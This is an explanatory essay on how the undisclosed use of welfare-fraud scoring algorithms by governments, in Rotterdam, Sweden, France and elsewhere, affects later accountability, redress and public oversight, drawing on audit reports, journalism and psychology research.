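# Does deploying AI without telling the public weaken later oversight of it?

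## What is invisible deployment, and how would we know that it weakened oversight?

Governments and companies use software to score, sort and make decisions about people, and some did so for years before the public found out. In 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman on welfare benefits, because a computer model had ranked her as a likely fraud. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. The model scored thousands of residents who did not know about it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023).

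An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, scores or ranks decisions about people, using methods that range from fixed rules to machine learning (statistical models that find patterns in past cases). Invisible deployment means using such a system without telling the public. The hidden period runs from the system's first use until the public finds out. Courts, auditors, legislatures, regulators and the people affected can all oversee a system once they know about it. The question is whether the hidden period weakens their later oversight.

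Rotterdam's model gave each of roughly 30,000 benefit recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, based on 315 facts and caseworker impressions. A risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to commit fraud, default or offend, which an official uses to choose whom to check or refuse. The consultancy Accenture built the original system, and its training data came from 12,707 past investigations. The city interviewed the people with the highest scores, unless it had checked them recently. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the system's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, a member of staff then decided whether the benefit was lawful.

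The definition has to be wide because crude software can affect a person as much as sophisticated software. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a review centred on US local government, covers explicitly programmed rules as well as machine learning. According to the review, New York City convened an expert task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent months failing to agree on how broadly to define their subject, including whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified. The city was also reluctant to give them data on the systems it already used, so they had to argue in the abstract.

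### What an operator can hide

An operator can hide that a system exists, that it played a part in a particular decision, or how it works.

- **Existence:** Sweden's social security agency deployed machine learning on benefit claims "largely in secret", as the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) found.
- **Part in a decision:** a Rotterdam claimant called in for an interview could not tell what role the risk score had played in the invitation.
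- **Workings:** it was no secret that US police departments used PredPol, which predicts where crime is likely to occur, but none of the 11 departments that two law professors approached revealed its algorithm.

Deployment is invisible when people don't know that an AI system exists or that it played a part in a decision. Secrecy about how a known system works is a separate problem with a large literature. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) reviews that literature and lists the usual reasons why a system's workings are opaque: trade secrecy, readers who cannot follow code, and models too complex for anyone to follow.

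Existence, use and workings can come apart in odd ways. The Arnold Foundation, a Texas nonprofit, published the formulas behind PSA, a tool that scores defendants awaiting trial. Its agreement with San Francisco's Superior Court nevertheless barred the court from disclosing any information about the tool, according to TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*. Anyone could read the formula, while the court that applied it could not discuss it. (The foundation later said it no longer required confidentiality.)

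People have to know that a system exists before they can ask how it works. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) separates shallow from deep government secrets in general by whether people know that something is being kept from them, building on the work of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what was said, faces a shallow secret. She can ask, complain or look for clues. If she doesn't know that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she won't know to do any of these things.

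Pozen also treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they know it. By these measures, Rotterdam's model was a fairly deep secret, though not a perfect one. City officials and Accenture knew of it, and internal auditors had examined it. But Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's audit office, concluded that claimants could not properly see how the algorithm figured in their re-examination. One resident, though, had learned enough to request his own risk scores some months before the report came out.

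A sensible test of whether a deployment was hidden is whether people knew enough about it to act. An operator might reply that nothing was hidden, since everyone on benefits knows that the city checks for fraud. Pozen anticipates this sort of argument, pointing out that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. A claimant can't act on the knowledge that fraud checks exist, but she can if she knows that a model selected her using particular data, some of which may be wrong.

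Pozen's framework needs one adjustment, because Scheppele's secrets are concealed on purpose and invisible deployment requires no such intent. The audit office found that Rotterdam had no complete list of its own algorithms, so the city could not have announced them all. The two law professors sent 42 records requests to governments across 23 US states, and many of those governments said they had no relevant records.

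The distinction also affects how long we say a hidden period lasted. Rotterdam began using its model in January 2017. The model's existence was public by April 2021, when newspapers reported the audit office's criticism, so the hidden period lasted at most four years and three months. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) gives six years, which is also correct, because it counts to March 2023, when journalists published a full picture of how the model worked.

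### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to make a decision and to use the method it uses. A claimant may accept that Rotterdam can check her benefits and still object to a model ranking her on 315 variables. Because legitimacy in this sense is an attitude, surveys and experiments can measure it. For the same reason, an operator can lose legitimacy over a system only once people know about it.

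Accountability is an actor's duty to explain its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, after which the actor may face consequences. This definition follows Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), who wanted a test narrow enough to show whether a given official or agency is accountable at all. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, and the consequences may include a fine, a forced resignation or ruinous publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because he argues that without that possibility the actor is merely providing information.

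The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens notes that audit offices usually cannot enforce their advice and depend on elected bodies to apply pressure. Rotterdam fits this pattern. The audit office made six recommendations, the city's executive accepted all of them, and the auditors explained their report to a council committee that September.

Engineers often use "accountability" to mean a system's capacity to trace and justify its outputs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register of government AI, distinguishes this technical sense from the social one, an ordinary person's ability to hold an institution responsible. A perfectly logged system that nobody outside the institution knows about could be accountable in the technical sense but not at all in the social sense.

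Publishing information does not amount to accountability. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite because it may give a forum the information it needs, but openness does not guarantee that any forum will look. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) adds an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency, in which information that its audience cannot understand or use is transparent in name only. In Rotterdam, the Algorithm Register entry lists age among the kinds of information that the model did not process, but Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), based on the model itself, lists age among the model's inputs. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the two descriptions may refer to different versions, but someone who read only the register would have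 no reason to check whether any version used age.

Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors answer for what they have already done. A period of hidden deployment therefore delays accountability without ruling it out, and the important question is how much the delay weakens it.

### How hidden periods end, and what to check afterwards

A hidden period can end in an announcement, where the operator is the first to reveal that it uses or will use a system, or in an exposure, where a journalist, court, auditor, researcher or leak reveals it first. An operator can announce a system before first using it, which leaves no hidden period, or three years afterward. The length of the hidden period and the way it ended are therefore separate facts about a case, and either could affect what happens next.

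Rotterdam had a chance to speak up about its model before the city's audit office publicly criticized it. An internal review commissioned by the city had already found that communication about the algorithm needed attention, according to a state secretary's written answers to MPs, published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

Even if Rotterdam promptly announced that it scores claimants, Ceelie would not know whether she was picked because of her score. For that she needs individual notice, which means telling the person affected that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them.

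Four questions make cases comparable:

1. Did the operator stop or change the system?
2. Could anyone find the people affected, and did those people get redress, meaning correction or compensation for a wrong decision?
3. Did anyone answer for it, in Bovens's sense of facing a forum that could impose consequences?
4. Did a binding rule follow?

The hidden period weakened oversight if these results came later, reached fewer people or never came, compared with what would have happened if the operator had announced the same system at the start.

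Rotterdam's record on the four questions is mixed. The city stopped using the model, in 2021 according to the reporters and in February 2022 according to the Algorithm Register. It then abandoned an improved version because it could not rule out bias.

The effect on redress is less clear. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) says one benefit of disclosure is that people can challenge the basis of an erroneous decision. In Rotterdam, that basis was hard to find out. A resident whom the Pulitzer Center calls Oran fought a fraud accusation in the courts from 2018 to 2021 and won back €6,000, but he did not learn from the litigation why the city had picked him. He had to request his file and wait five months for it. Ceelie's investigation ended with no finding against her, so she had nothing obvious to appeal. In 2023 she was considering taking the city to court.

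The city did answer to its audit office. As for a binding rule, the state secretary told MPs in June 2021 that municipalities were responsible for keeping track of their own algorithms, and that the ministry was still studying whether a public register (a published list of the systems an authority uses) was needed.

### Two limits on the evidence

Researchers can study only the systems that came to light, which creates a severe selection problem. Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries and contacted dozens of cities. It made Rotterdam its central case because no other city would share its code. Even there, Feathers reports, the journalists got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts. Europe's best-documented welfare algorithm is therefore one whose operator was unusually forthcoming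 and also disclosed data by mistake.

Official knowledge does not fill the gap. The same state secretary told MPs that he had no overview of how municipalities used algorithms. He also said he had received no signals of similar problems elsewhere, but without that overview, this is very weak evidence that there were none. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest result of any indicator it tracks.

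Selection can distort the public's view of unannounced systems. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 systems are running unannounced and 20 of them are seriously faulty. Half of the faulty ones come to light because they hurt people who complain, along with one in twenty of the sound ones. The public then hears of 14 systems, 10 of them faulty, and concludes that about 70% of unannounced systems are bad, when the true figure is 20%. But if the worst operators are the best at keeping quiet, the known cases will be milder than those that stay hidden. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so counts of scandals cannot give a rate of harm.

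The comparison problem is that a faulty system does damage whether or not anyone has announced it, so only the extra damage can be attributed to hiding it. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts told its reporters that the model did little better than random selection. Both would have been true even if the launch had been well publicised, but an announcement might have changed how soon somebody noticed.

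The Rotterdam case shows how easily the two get mixed up. Oran suffered badly from his investigation, but his file showed that the city had picked him as part of a check on single men, not because the algorithm selected him. The algorithm flagged at most a third of the people the city investigated each year. Benefit penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021, but the city had been softening its welfare rules since 2020, so the drop may not be a result of exposure.

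Exposure also leads to different outcomes in different places. Feathers describes MiDAS, a fraud-detection system in Michigan that had a 93% error rate and wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years after MiDAS launched, and after lawsuits in state and federal courts, Michigan was still using a reformed version of it, and the claimants' lawyers still did not fully understand its design.

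A clean test would compare faulty and sound systems, with some of each announced and some hidden. Most of the documented cases involve systems that were both faulty and hidden. Experiments on legitimacy can get around this problem by describing the same system to everyone and varying only how people learn of it. Redress and accountability are much harder to study in a laboratory, so the evidence has to come from real cases in which somebody would have taken a specific step earlier had they known about the system.

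## Why might a hidden period make later oversight weaker, or stronger?

Learning about a system late weakens oversight only if something is lost in the meantime. By the time the public finds out, the system may be harder to change, people may be less ready to object to it, or they may no longer have the legal means to reopen old decisions. The operator may also have been under less pressure to be careful. There is also a reasonable argument that the delay strengthens oversight, because a scandal gets attention that an official notice would not.

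### Systems get harder to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

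Suppose a benefits office starts using a risk score. In the first months, its caseworkers still know how to pick files by hand, and the office could drop the score within a week. Then the office moves those caseworkers to other jobs, signs a longer contract with the vendor and writes the expected savings into its budget. Other departments start asking for the scores. If a journalist reveals the score in year five, dropping it means hiring people, retraining them and finding the money.

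An announced system would become entrenched in the same way, so entrenchment alone doesn't count against hiding. Hiding changes who can object while the system is still easy to change. In the first few months, even that loss is smaller than it looks because of the other half of the dilemma, which is that a new system has no results to judge it by. In January 2017, nobody could have used results to show that Rotterdam's model discriminated, since it had not produced any. The second and third years probably matter more, because results exist by then and the office could still manage without the software. If the system is hidden, only its operator can use that time to examine the results and make changes.

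How much an operator relies on the software may matter more than how long the software has been in use. Rotterdam, which had other ways of choosing whom to investigate, gave up its model, while Michigan kept a reformed version of MiDAS, its unemployment fraud system. Both cases are consistent with this explanation, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

### People may go easier on a system that already exists

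Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009) argued in *The Existence Bias* that people treat the mere existence of something as a sign that it is good. In one experiment, they described two possible degree requirements to students and varied which one they said the university already had. Students tended to rate the existing requirement more favourably.

The students had not grown attached to the rule. They had only read a short text stating which rule was in force. Someone who learns from a newspaper that the city has been scoring claimants for four years is in roughly the same position. If the effect carries over, people will judge a system they discover already running more leniently than they would have judged the same system as a proposal, even though they had no chance to grow attached to it.

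A longer history may help it further. The same three psychologists later varied how long something had supposedly existed, as the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes. Students liked a degree requirement more the longer they believed it had been in place. In another of the five studies, people tasted the same chocolate and rated it higher if they believed the brand had been on sale for 73 years rather than three. Crandall and other colleagues also tested the idea on a practice much closer to a government secret. People accepted torture more readily when it was presented as something soldiers had already done than as something new, according to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a psychologist's blog post about follow-up work.

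The effect isn't universal, though. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) concluded that it depends on how strongly a person resists change, and found that Americans who identified more as Republican were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice. In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) tested the degree requirements again with 137 students and found no overall preference for the existing rule.

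Students demanded stronger reasons for switching to a requirement than for keeping it, with average scores of 6.36 and 5.34 on a nine-point scale. Across seven samples and 535 people, the difference was 0.69 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of research. This matters for oversight because it suggests people can demand stronger reasons for ending an existing arrangement than for keeping it, even if they don't like it.

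In another experiment, Blanchar and colleagues told 130 students that their city either allowed or banned billboards, then showed them findings in eight categories. When the findings were evenly split, students rated the case for keeping the current law as stronger than the case for changing it. When twice as many categories favoured changing the law as keeping it, they rated the two cases about equally.

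For a hidden algorithm, this means that the burden of proof shifts from the operator to its critics. Before launch, the operator would have to persuade a council that the software is good enough to start using. After exposure, critics have to persuade the council that it is bad enough to stop using, and mixed evidence, which most audits produce, favours the operator. In the same research, however, students considering a new degree programme set no higher a bar than students judging an existing rule, perhaps because other programmes already used both requirements. An operator that announces its plans may therefore also get the easier standard if it can point to ten other cities with the same software.

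A related line of work concerns the moment when a change takes effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin tested whether people start to explain away a change's drawbacks once it becomes real. She ran three field studies, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes:

- **A ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco.** People who answered a survey just after the ban started viewed it more positively than people who answered just before.
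- **A ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario.** Laurin asked smokers twice how much of their smoking took place there. Those who answered the second survey after the ban started gave lower figures for their earlier smoking than they had given at first, as if the ban had cost them less. Those who answered just before it started did not change their figures.
- **Donald Trump's first inauguration.** Americans rated his presidency more favourably in the three days after he took office than they had beforehand, including people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

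The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the smoking study had 248 participants and the inauguration study had 621. It also considers whether people had found the change better than they feared. Laurin asked participants whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of Trump, and the shift appeared whether or not they had.

Larger, more recent studies point the same way. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm examined surveys on smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits, then ran experiments. Half the participants judged a measure that was about to start, and half judged one that had supposedly been in force for a year. The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) reports that resistance was much stronger before a measure started than afterwards. The surveys covered 49,674 people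 and the six experiments 4,629, according to *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a summary of the research. The researchers attribute the difference to people dwelling on what they personally stand to lose before a change, and noticing the benefits to society more afterwards.

If that is right, an operator that launches in secret skips the period when opposition would have been strongest, because the public finds out only after the launch. It also skips the votes, hearings and consultations that tend to come before a launch.

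These findings may not apply to a hidden deployment, for two reasons. First, earlier work by Laurin and colleagues found that people accept a restriction when they feel stuck with it, but are less content when they think it isn't definite (Medical Xpress, 2011). Exposure often makes a system's future uncertain, because politicians promise reviews and lawyers file suits, and that uncertainty could revive resistance. Second, and more importantly, Laurin's three changes were all public knowledge in advance, and the other experiments described ordinary policies that nobody was accused of concealing. Anger at the concealment could easily outweigh a mild preference for existing arrangements. Experiments on AI disclosure, covered later, test how people react to concealment.

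### Operators face less pressure while nobody is looking

The best measurement of how low visibility affects a public authority comes from road tolls. A driver who pays cash has to count out the toll, while electronic collection deducts it automatically. In *E-ZTAX* (2009), the economist Amy Finkelstein asked whether authorities charge more when drivers notice the toll less. She collected toll histories, averaging 50 years each, for 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels, 87 of which had adopted electronic collection by 2005.

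Drivers noticed tolls less when they paid electronically. Finkelstein surveyed 214 people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike, and 85% of those who paid electronically got the toll wrong, compared with 31% of those who paid cash. After a facility introduced electronic collection, its toll grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have, when average growth was 2%. After about 14 years, when drivers were paying about 60% of tolls electronically, tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would have been under cash collection alone.

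Part of the explanation seems to be political. Authorities that took only cash were 2.9 percentage points less likely to raise tolls in state election years than in other years. With electronic collection, this restraint disappeared on average, although the change shows up clearly only in years when the legislature was up for election and the governor was not. Finkelstein also checked whether authorities had gone electronic as part of construction projects that would have raised tolls anyway, and whether tolls, traffic or revenue had been shifting before the switch, but neither explained the result.

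For an algorithmic decision system, scoring more people, lowering the threshold for investigation, or finding new uses for the same data would be the equivalent of raising a toll. Any driver could have looked up the tolls, so concealing a system completely should loosen the restraint on expanding it at least as much. The incentive to expand is weaker in some settings, though, because a higher toll brings in money immediately, while a benefits office has to pay for every extra investigation.

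Two details of the toll study suggest that better information may not fix this. First, electronic payers in Massachusetts who got the toll wrong overestimated it on average, so the rise in tolls can't be explained by drivers thinking they were low. Drivers had stopped keeping track, and an authority can raise a charge that people don't track without many of them noticing. Second, some authorities sent their electronic customers monthly statements, and Finkelstein found no sign that tolls rose more slowly there. Her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, but the result gives reason to doubt that individual notice restores public pressure by itself.

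The political scientist Suzanne Mettler described a broader version of the problem in *The Submerged State* (2011). Much American social policy works through tax breaks and subsidised private companies, so people benefit from it without recognising it as government policy. In a survey she used, about 60% of people who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social program. Mettler argued that voters can't defend or oppose policies they don't see, while the industries that profit from those policies are aware of them and lobby accordingly. A hidden algorithm leaves a similar imbalance, because the vendor and the agency's managers can argue over the contract every year while the people the software scores cannot take part.

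The imbalance also affects whether the operator fixes mistakes. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* treats operators as agents who are supposed to act for the public but have interests of their own, such as saving effort or avoiding embarrassment. Operators usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. The article argues that such claims can also hide poor design, so courts and regulators shouldn't accept them without question. Both claims are about keeping a system's workings secret, and they rarely explain why an operator couldn't admit that the system exists.

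### Deadlines pass and records disappear

The law usually gives people a fixed time to appeal a decision or sue. Organisations also delete records after a set period, and privacy law often requires this because keeping personal data longer than necessary puts the people concerned at risk. Both rules are sensible when people know what has happened to them. But the longer an AI deployment stays hidden, the more deadlines pass and records are deleted before the people affected know they have a reason to act.

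In a hypothetical case, an agency uses unannounced software to make 2,000 adverse decisions a month, and 5% of them, or 100, are wrong. By the time a newspaper reveals the software 60 months later, the agency has made 6,000 wrong decisions.

Say people have three months to appeal, counted from the date of each decision. On the day of exposure, only the people wronged in the last three months are still in time, which is 300 people. Say also that the agency keeps its records for 24 months. It can then reconstruct 2,400 of the wrong decisions, and for the other 3,600 there is nothing left to check. The number of people who can both appeal and support the appeal with records depends on the two rules together:

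| | Agency keeps records for 24 months | Agency keeps all records |
|---|---|---|
| Three months run from each decision | 300 | 300 |
| Three months run from discovery | 2,400 | 6,000 |

Reopening all 6,000 decisions requires both keeping every record and counting the three months from discovery. Keeping the records doesn't help people whose deadline to appeal has already passed. Counting from discovery helps a great deal, but people whose files are gone may still be unable to win an appeal.

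Under the stricter deadline, each hidden month after the third adds 100 wrong decisions, but the number of people who can still meet the deadline stays at 300. They make up a quarter of the total if the system is exposed after one year and a twentieth if it is exposed after five. Had people known about the system earlier, their appeals might also have revealed the fault. If the agency had fixed it at 12 months, there would have been 1,200 wrong decisions instead of 6,000.

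A person who loses her benefits can appeal in time without knowing that software was involved, because she can see the loss. Oran won money back without learning why Rotterdam had picked him. But he waited five months for his file, so under a three-month limit he would have had to appeal before he could read it. "Discovery" could also mean the day a person received a letter, lost money or learned that software was to blame. In Michigan, people whom MiDAS had accused fought the state in court over when their deadline had started to run. Even a full set of old inputs may not be enough to check a past score. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year, so checking a score from 2018 requires the 2018 version of the model.

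A legislature can still extend a deadline or set up a compensation scheme, and an agency can reopen old cases on its own initiative. But these remedies depend on the legislature or agency choosing to help, whereas a person who appeals in time can insist on an answer.

### A scandal may do more than a notice

The case for expecting stronger oversight after exposure draws on a famous article about the US Congress. Scholars had complained that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that these critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In what they called police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about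 them and seek a remedy. Legislators then step in when someone raises the alarm.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms. Patrols spend time mostly on conduct that harms nobody, and because they check only a sample, they can easily miss the serious violations. An alarm points to a problem that voters already care about, and the legislator who responds gets the credit.

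On this view, an official notice that a city plans to use a risk score is unlikely to prompt action, because no one has been harmed yet, few people read it and politicians gain little by objecting. A front-page story about a secret algorithm that accused innocent people has named victims, documents and an obvious culprit, so it could lead to hearings, resignations and new laws that the notice would not have produced.

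Fire-alarm oversight works only if a person who suffers harm notices it, connects it to something the operator did, and knows of a body that will listen and can act. Concealment usually leaves the harm visible but hides its link to the operator's actions. Pepita Ceelie knew about her investigation but not about the model behind it. If a hundred people in her position each blamed bad luck or an unpleasant official, they would all have grievances, but none would raise an alarm about the model.

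Even a well-informed victim can't detect some harms. A mother can't tell from her own case that a model flags mothers more often than other people, because that takes a comparison across thousands of cases. People who benefit from a mistake also have little reason to report it. Patrols, in which inspectors look for problems without waiting for a complaint, are better suited to these harms. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes a kind of patrol that takes little effort. Operators disclose how often their systems get decisions wrong, in which direction and for which groups, and inspectors demand more information if they see a bad pattern. But inspectors can do this only if they know that the system exists.

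While a system is hidden, the public can't raise the alarm about it, but exposure then brings unusually strong scrutiny. Whether oversight ends up weaker or stronger depends heavily on how often hidden systems are exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 faulty systems are in use. If the operators announce them all, the resulting scrutiny leads to 30 being corrected. If the operators hide them all, journalists and auditors expose only a third, and 60% of those are corrected, twice the rate for announced systems. That makes 20 corrections, and they come years later. Hiding produces more corrections only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance of correction after exposure is greater than the chance of correction after announcement. In this example, more than half of the hidden systems would have to be exposed.

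Nobody knows how likely a hidden deployment is to be exposed, so comparing the most publicized scandals with the average public notice doesn't show that secrecy is good for oversight.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations about real cases, and some of them conflict.

| Explanation | What the cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
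| Entrenchment | Operators patch the systems they rely on most and drop the ones they can do without; long use makes withdrawal rarer | Operators drop old, central systems as readily as new ones |
| Acceptance | Councils and voters approve a running system that they would have refused as a proposal | Exposed systems meet more opposition than similar announced ones |
| Low visibility | Systems spread to more people and more uses while hidden, and more slowly after exposure | Announced systems spread just as fast |
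| Lost remedies | Redress goes mainly to recent victims unless a court or legislature reopens old cases | People wronged early get redress as often as people wronged late, without special measures |
| Mobilisation | Exposure leads to quicker and tougher action than the announcement of a similar system | Exposure passes with little action, or action comes only where announcement would have brought it too |

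Acceptance and mobilisation imply opposite public reactions. A fairly direct test is when a police force asks elected officials to approve a tool after its use has been exposed, because the officials are voting on something officers already use. Approval wouldn't be conclusive, since the officials might also have approved the tool before it was in use, but a refusal would be hard to explain if acceptance were a strong effect.

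The explanations also differ on whether it matters how a hidden period ends. Entrenchment, low visibility and lost remedies depend on how long the public did not know about the system, while mobilisation depends on someone other than the operator revealing it. If an operator announces its system after five years, people should therefore face the same expired deadlines and missing files as if a journalist had exposed it, but there should be less public anger to help get the rules changed.

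## What happened when hidden welfare algorithms were revealed?

Welfare agencies in Sweden, France, Michigan and Australia each ran a large algorithmic system for years before the public learned something important about it. What they hid varied, and only the Swedish agency came close to hiding the whole system.

| | First use | What people did not know | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2013 | That a model had picked them for investigation | Journalists using a watchdog's data, November 2024 |
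| France | 2010 | Which facts raised their risk score | A digital rights group, from 2022 |
| Michigan | October 2013 | That software alone had accused them of fraud | Claimants' lawyers and a local newspaper, 2015 |
| Australia | 2015 | That government lawyers had advised against the method | A court case in 2019, then a Royal Commission in 2022–23 |

### Sweden: the watchdog reported and little happened

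The Swedish Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine learning system in 2013 that scores benefit applicants and triggers an investigation if the score is high enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The model outsiders know most about covered temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. People inside the agency called the algorithms its "best-kept secret", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024). Parents under investigation did not know that a model had flagged them, and some lost their payments during the investigation.

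Several official bodies did know about the practice. In 2016 Sweden's Integrity Committee called it "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to privacy. In 2018 the ISF, the independent body that supervises the agency, concluded that the parental benefit model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis. In 2020 its own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, but the agency kept using it.

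This makes it hard to say how long the model was hidden. Anyone who read the ISF's report in 2018 could have learned about the model, five years after the agency introduced it. But the parents had no particular reason to read supervisory reports, and the model stayed hidden from them for another six years.

Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its algorithms in October 2021, and the agency repeatedly refused its requests over the next three years. It would not even tell reporters how many people its models had flagged. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency told them the figures were confidential. The ISF then gave them the dataset behind its 2018 report, which the agency had refused to release.

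That dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, with the result of each investigation. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group matters because it shows how often each kind of applicant makes mistakes when no model is choosing whom to check. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* sets out the comparison that the newsroom made with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet:

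| Group | Compared with | How much more often the model flagged them | The same, among people who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background | People with a Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People without a degree | People with a degree | 3.31 times | More than 3 times |
| People earning below the median | People earning above it | 2.97 times | More than 3 times |

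These relative differences are large, but the model selected about one in 200 of the roughly 978,000 applications, so even a tripled chance of a wrongful investigation was low for any one parent.

The four rows also differ in how strongly they count against the agency. When the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was right 1.20 times as often as when it flagged someone with a Swedish background, and the gap was similar for people without degrees. The agency could argue that the model flagged these groups more because they made more mistakes. It can't make that argument about women, so that finding is the hardest to explain away. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags were slightly less accurate for them.

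The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The agency refused to release the model's code and inputs, or any data newer than 2017, so outsiders can't tell whether the model treated people the same way in 2024. The agency wrote a fairness procedure after the ISF's criticism, and the model passed when Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through it. This was largely because the first test flags a problem only if a group's share among the people selected doubles, halves, or moves by more than 30 percentage points.

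The agency argued that selection isn't a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that openness would help fraudsters. The second argument depends on fraud being common. To estimate how common it was, caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without establishing whether the parent had meant to cheat. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud, compared with just over 6% under a four-day threshold. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two days, again arguing that openness would make fraud easier.

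The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, seven months after the story appeared. It wanted to find out how the agency used personal data to select parents for checks, and whether that complied with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier.

IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the model was lawful. In its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY reasoned that the processing it had meant to examine was over and the agency that ran it had no current plans to resume it, so there was no reason to investigate further. IMY also ordered nothing for the parents whom the model had flagged over the previous twelve years. An IMY lawyer said that any risks with the system had ceased, but this is true only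 for future applicants.

Operators can apparently end this kind of inquiry by switching off the system, which gives them an incentive to do so to avoid an adverse finding. Switching it off protects future applicants, but it also deprives earlier applicants of a finding they could have used.

Press coverage probably contributed to the agency's decision to drop the model, though it is hard to be sure. The ISF's report had not led the agency to stop using the model in seven years, but the agency dropped it within about nine months of the press coverage. However, the agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to check whether the model complied with the EU's new AI Act. It also said that it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to serve the same purpose reasonably well. Having this data would also explain why it could drop such an old system so easily.

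In the terms McCubbins and Schwartz used for Congress, "fire alarm" oversight, prompted by outsiders, worked here where "police patrol" oversight, carried out by officials, had not. But the journalists relied on data from the ISF's 2018 inspection, without which they would have had little more than three years of refusals.

### France: the fund published the new model and withheld the old one

The French family benefits fund, Cnaf, was less secretive about its scoring. Its local offices have used the scores since 2010 to choose whom to check. Every month, an algorithm estimates how likely each household is to have been overpaid. *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024), a legal challenge by the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, explains how the fund builds the model. Inspectors go through about 10,500 randomly chosen files a year. Statisticians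 then look for facts that distinguish the overpaid households from the rest and combine them in a logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact and turns the total into a probability. For the version designed in 2018, they searched 4,360 variables and kept 41. The target was an overpayment of at least €600 over six months, whether or not anyone had meant to cheat.

Politicians knew about the algorithm well before outsiders saw any of its code. According to a record published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a witness told a parliamentary inquiry into benefit fraud that in 2012 the fund had recommended targeting people born outside the European Union. The fund answered that it no longer applied that instruction and that a neutral algorithm now selected the files, but it refused to hand the algorithm over. Later an MP asked the minister for the code and a full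 list of its variables. In a reply also published by the Assemblée nationale, the minister began by saying that the government had obtained the algorithm's main characteristics and that such checks were necessary.

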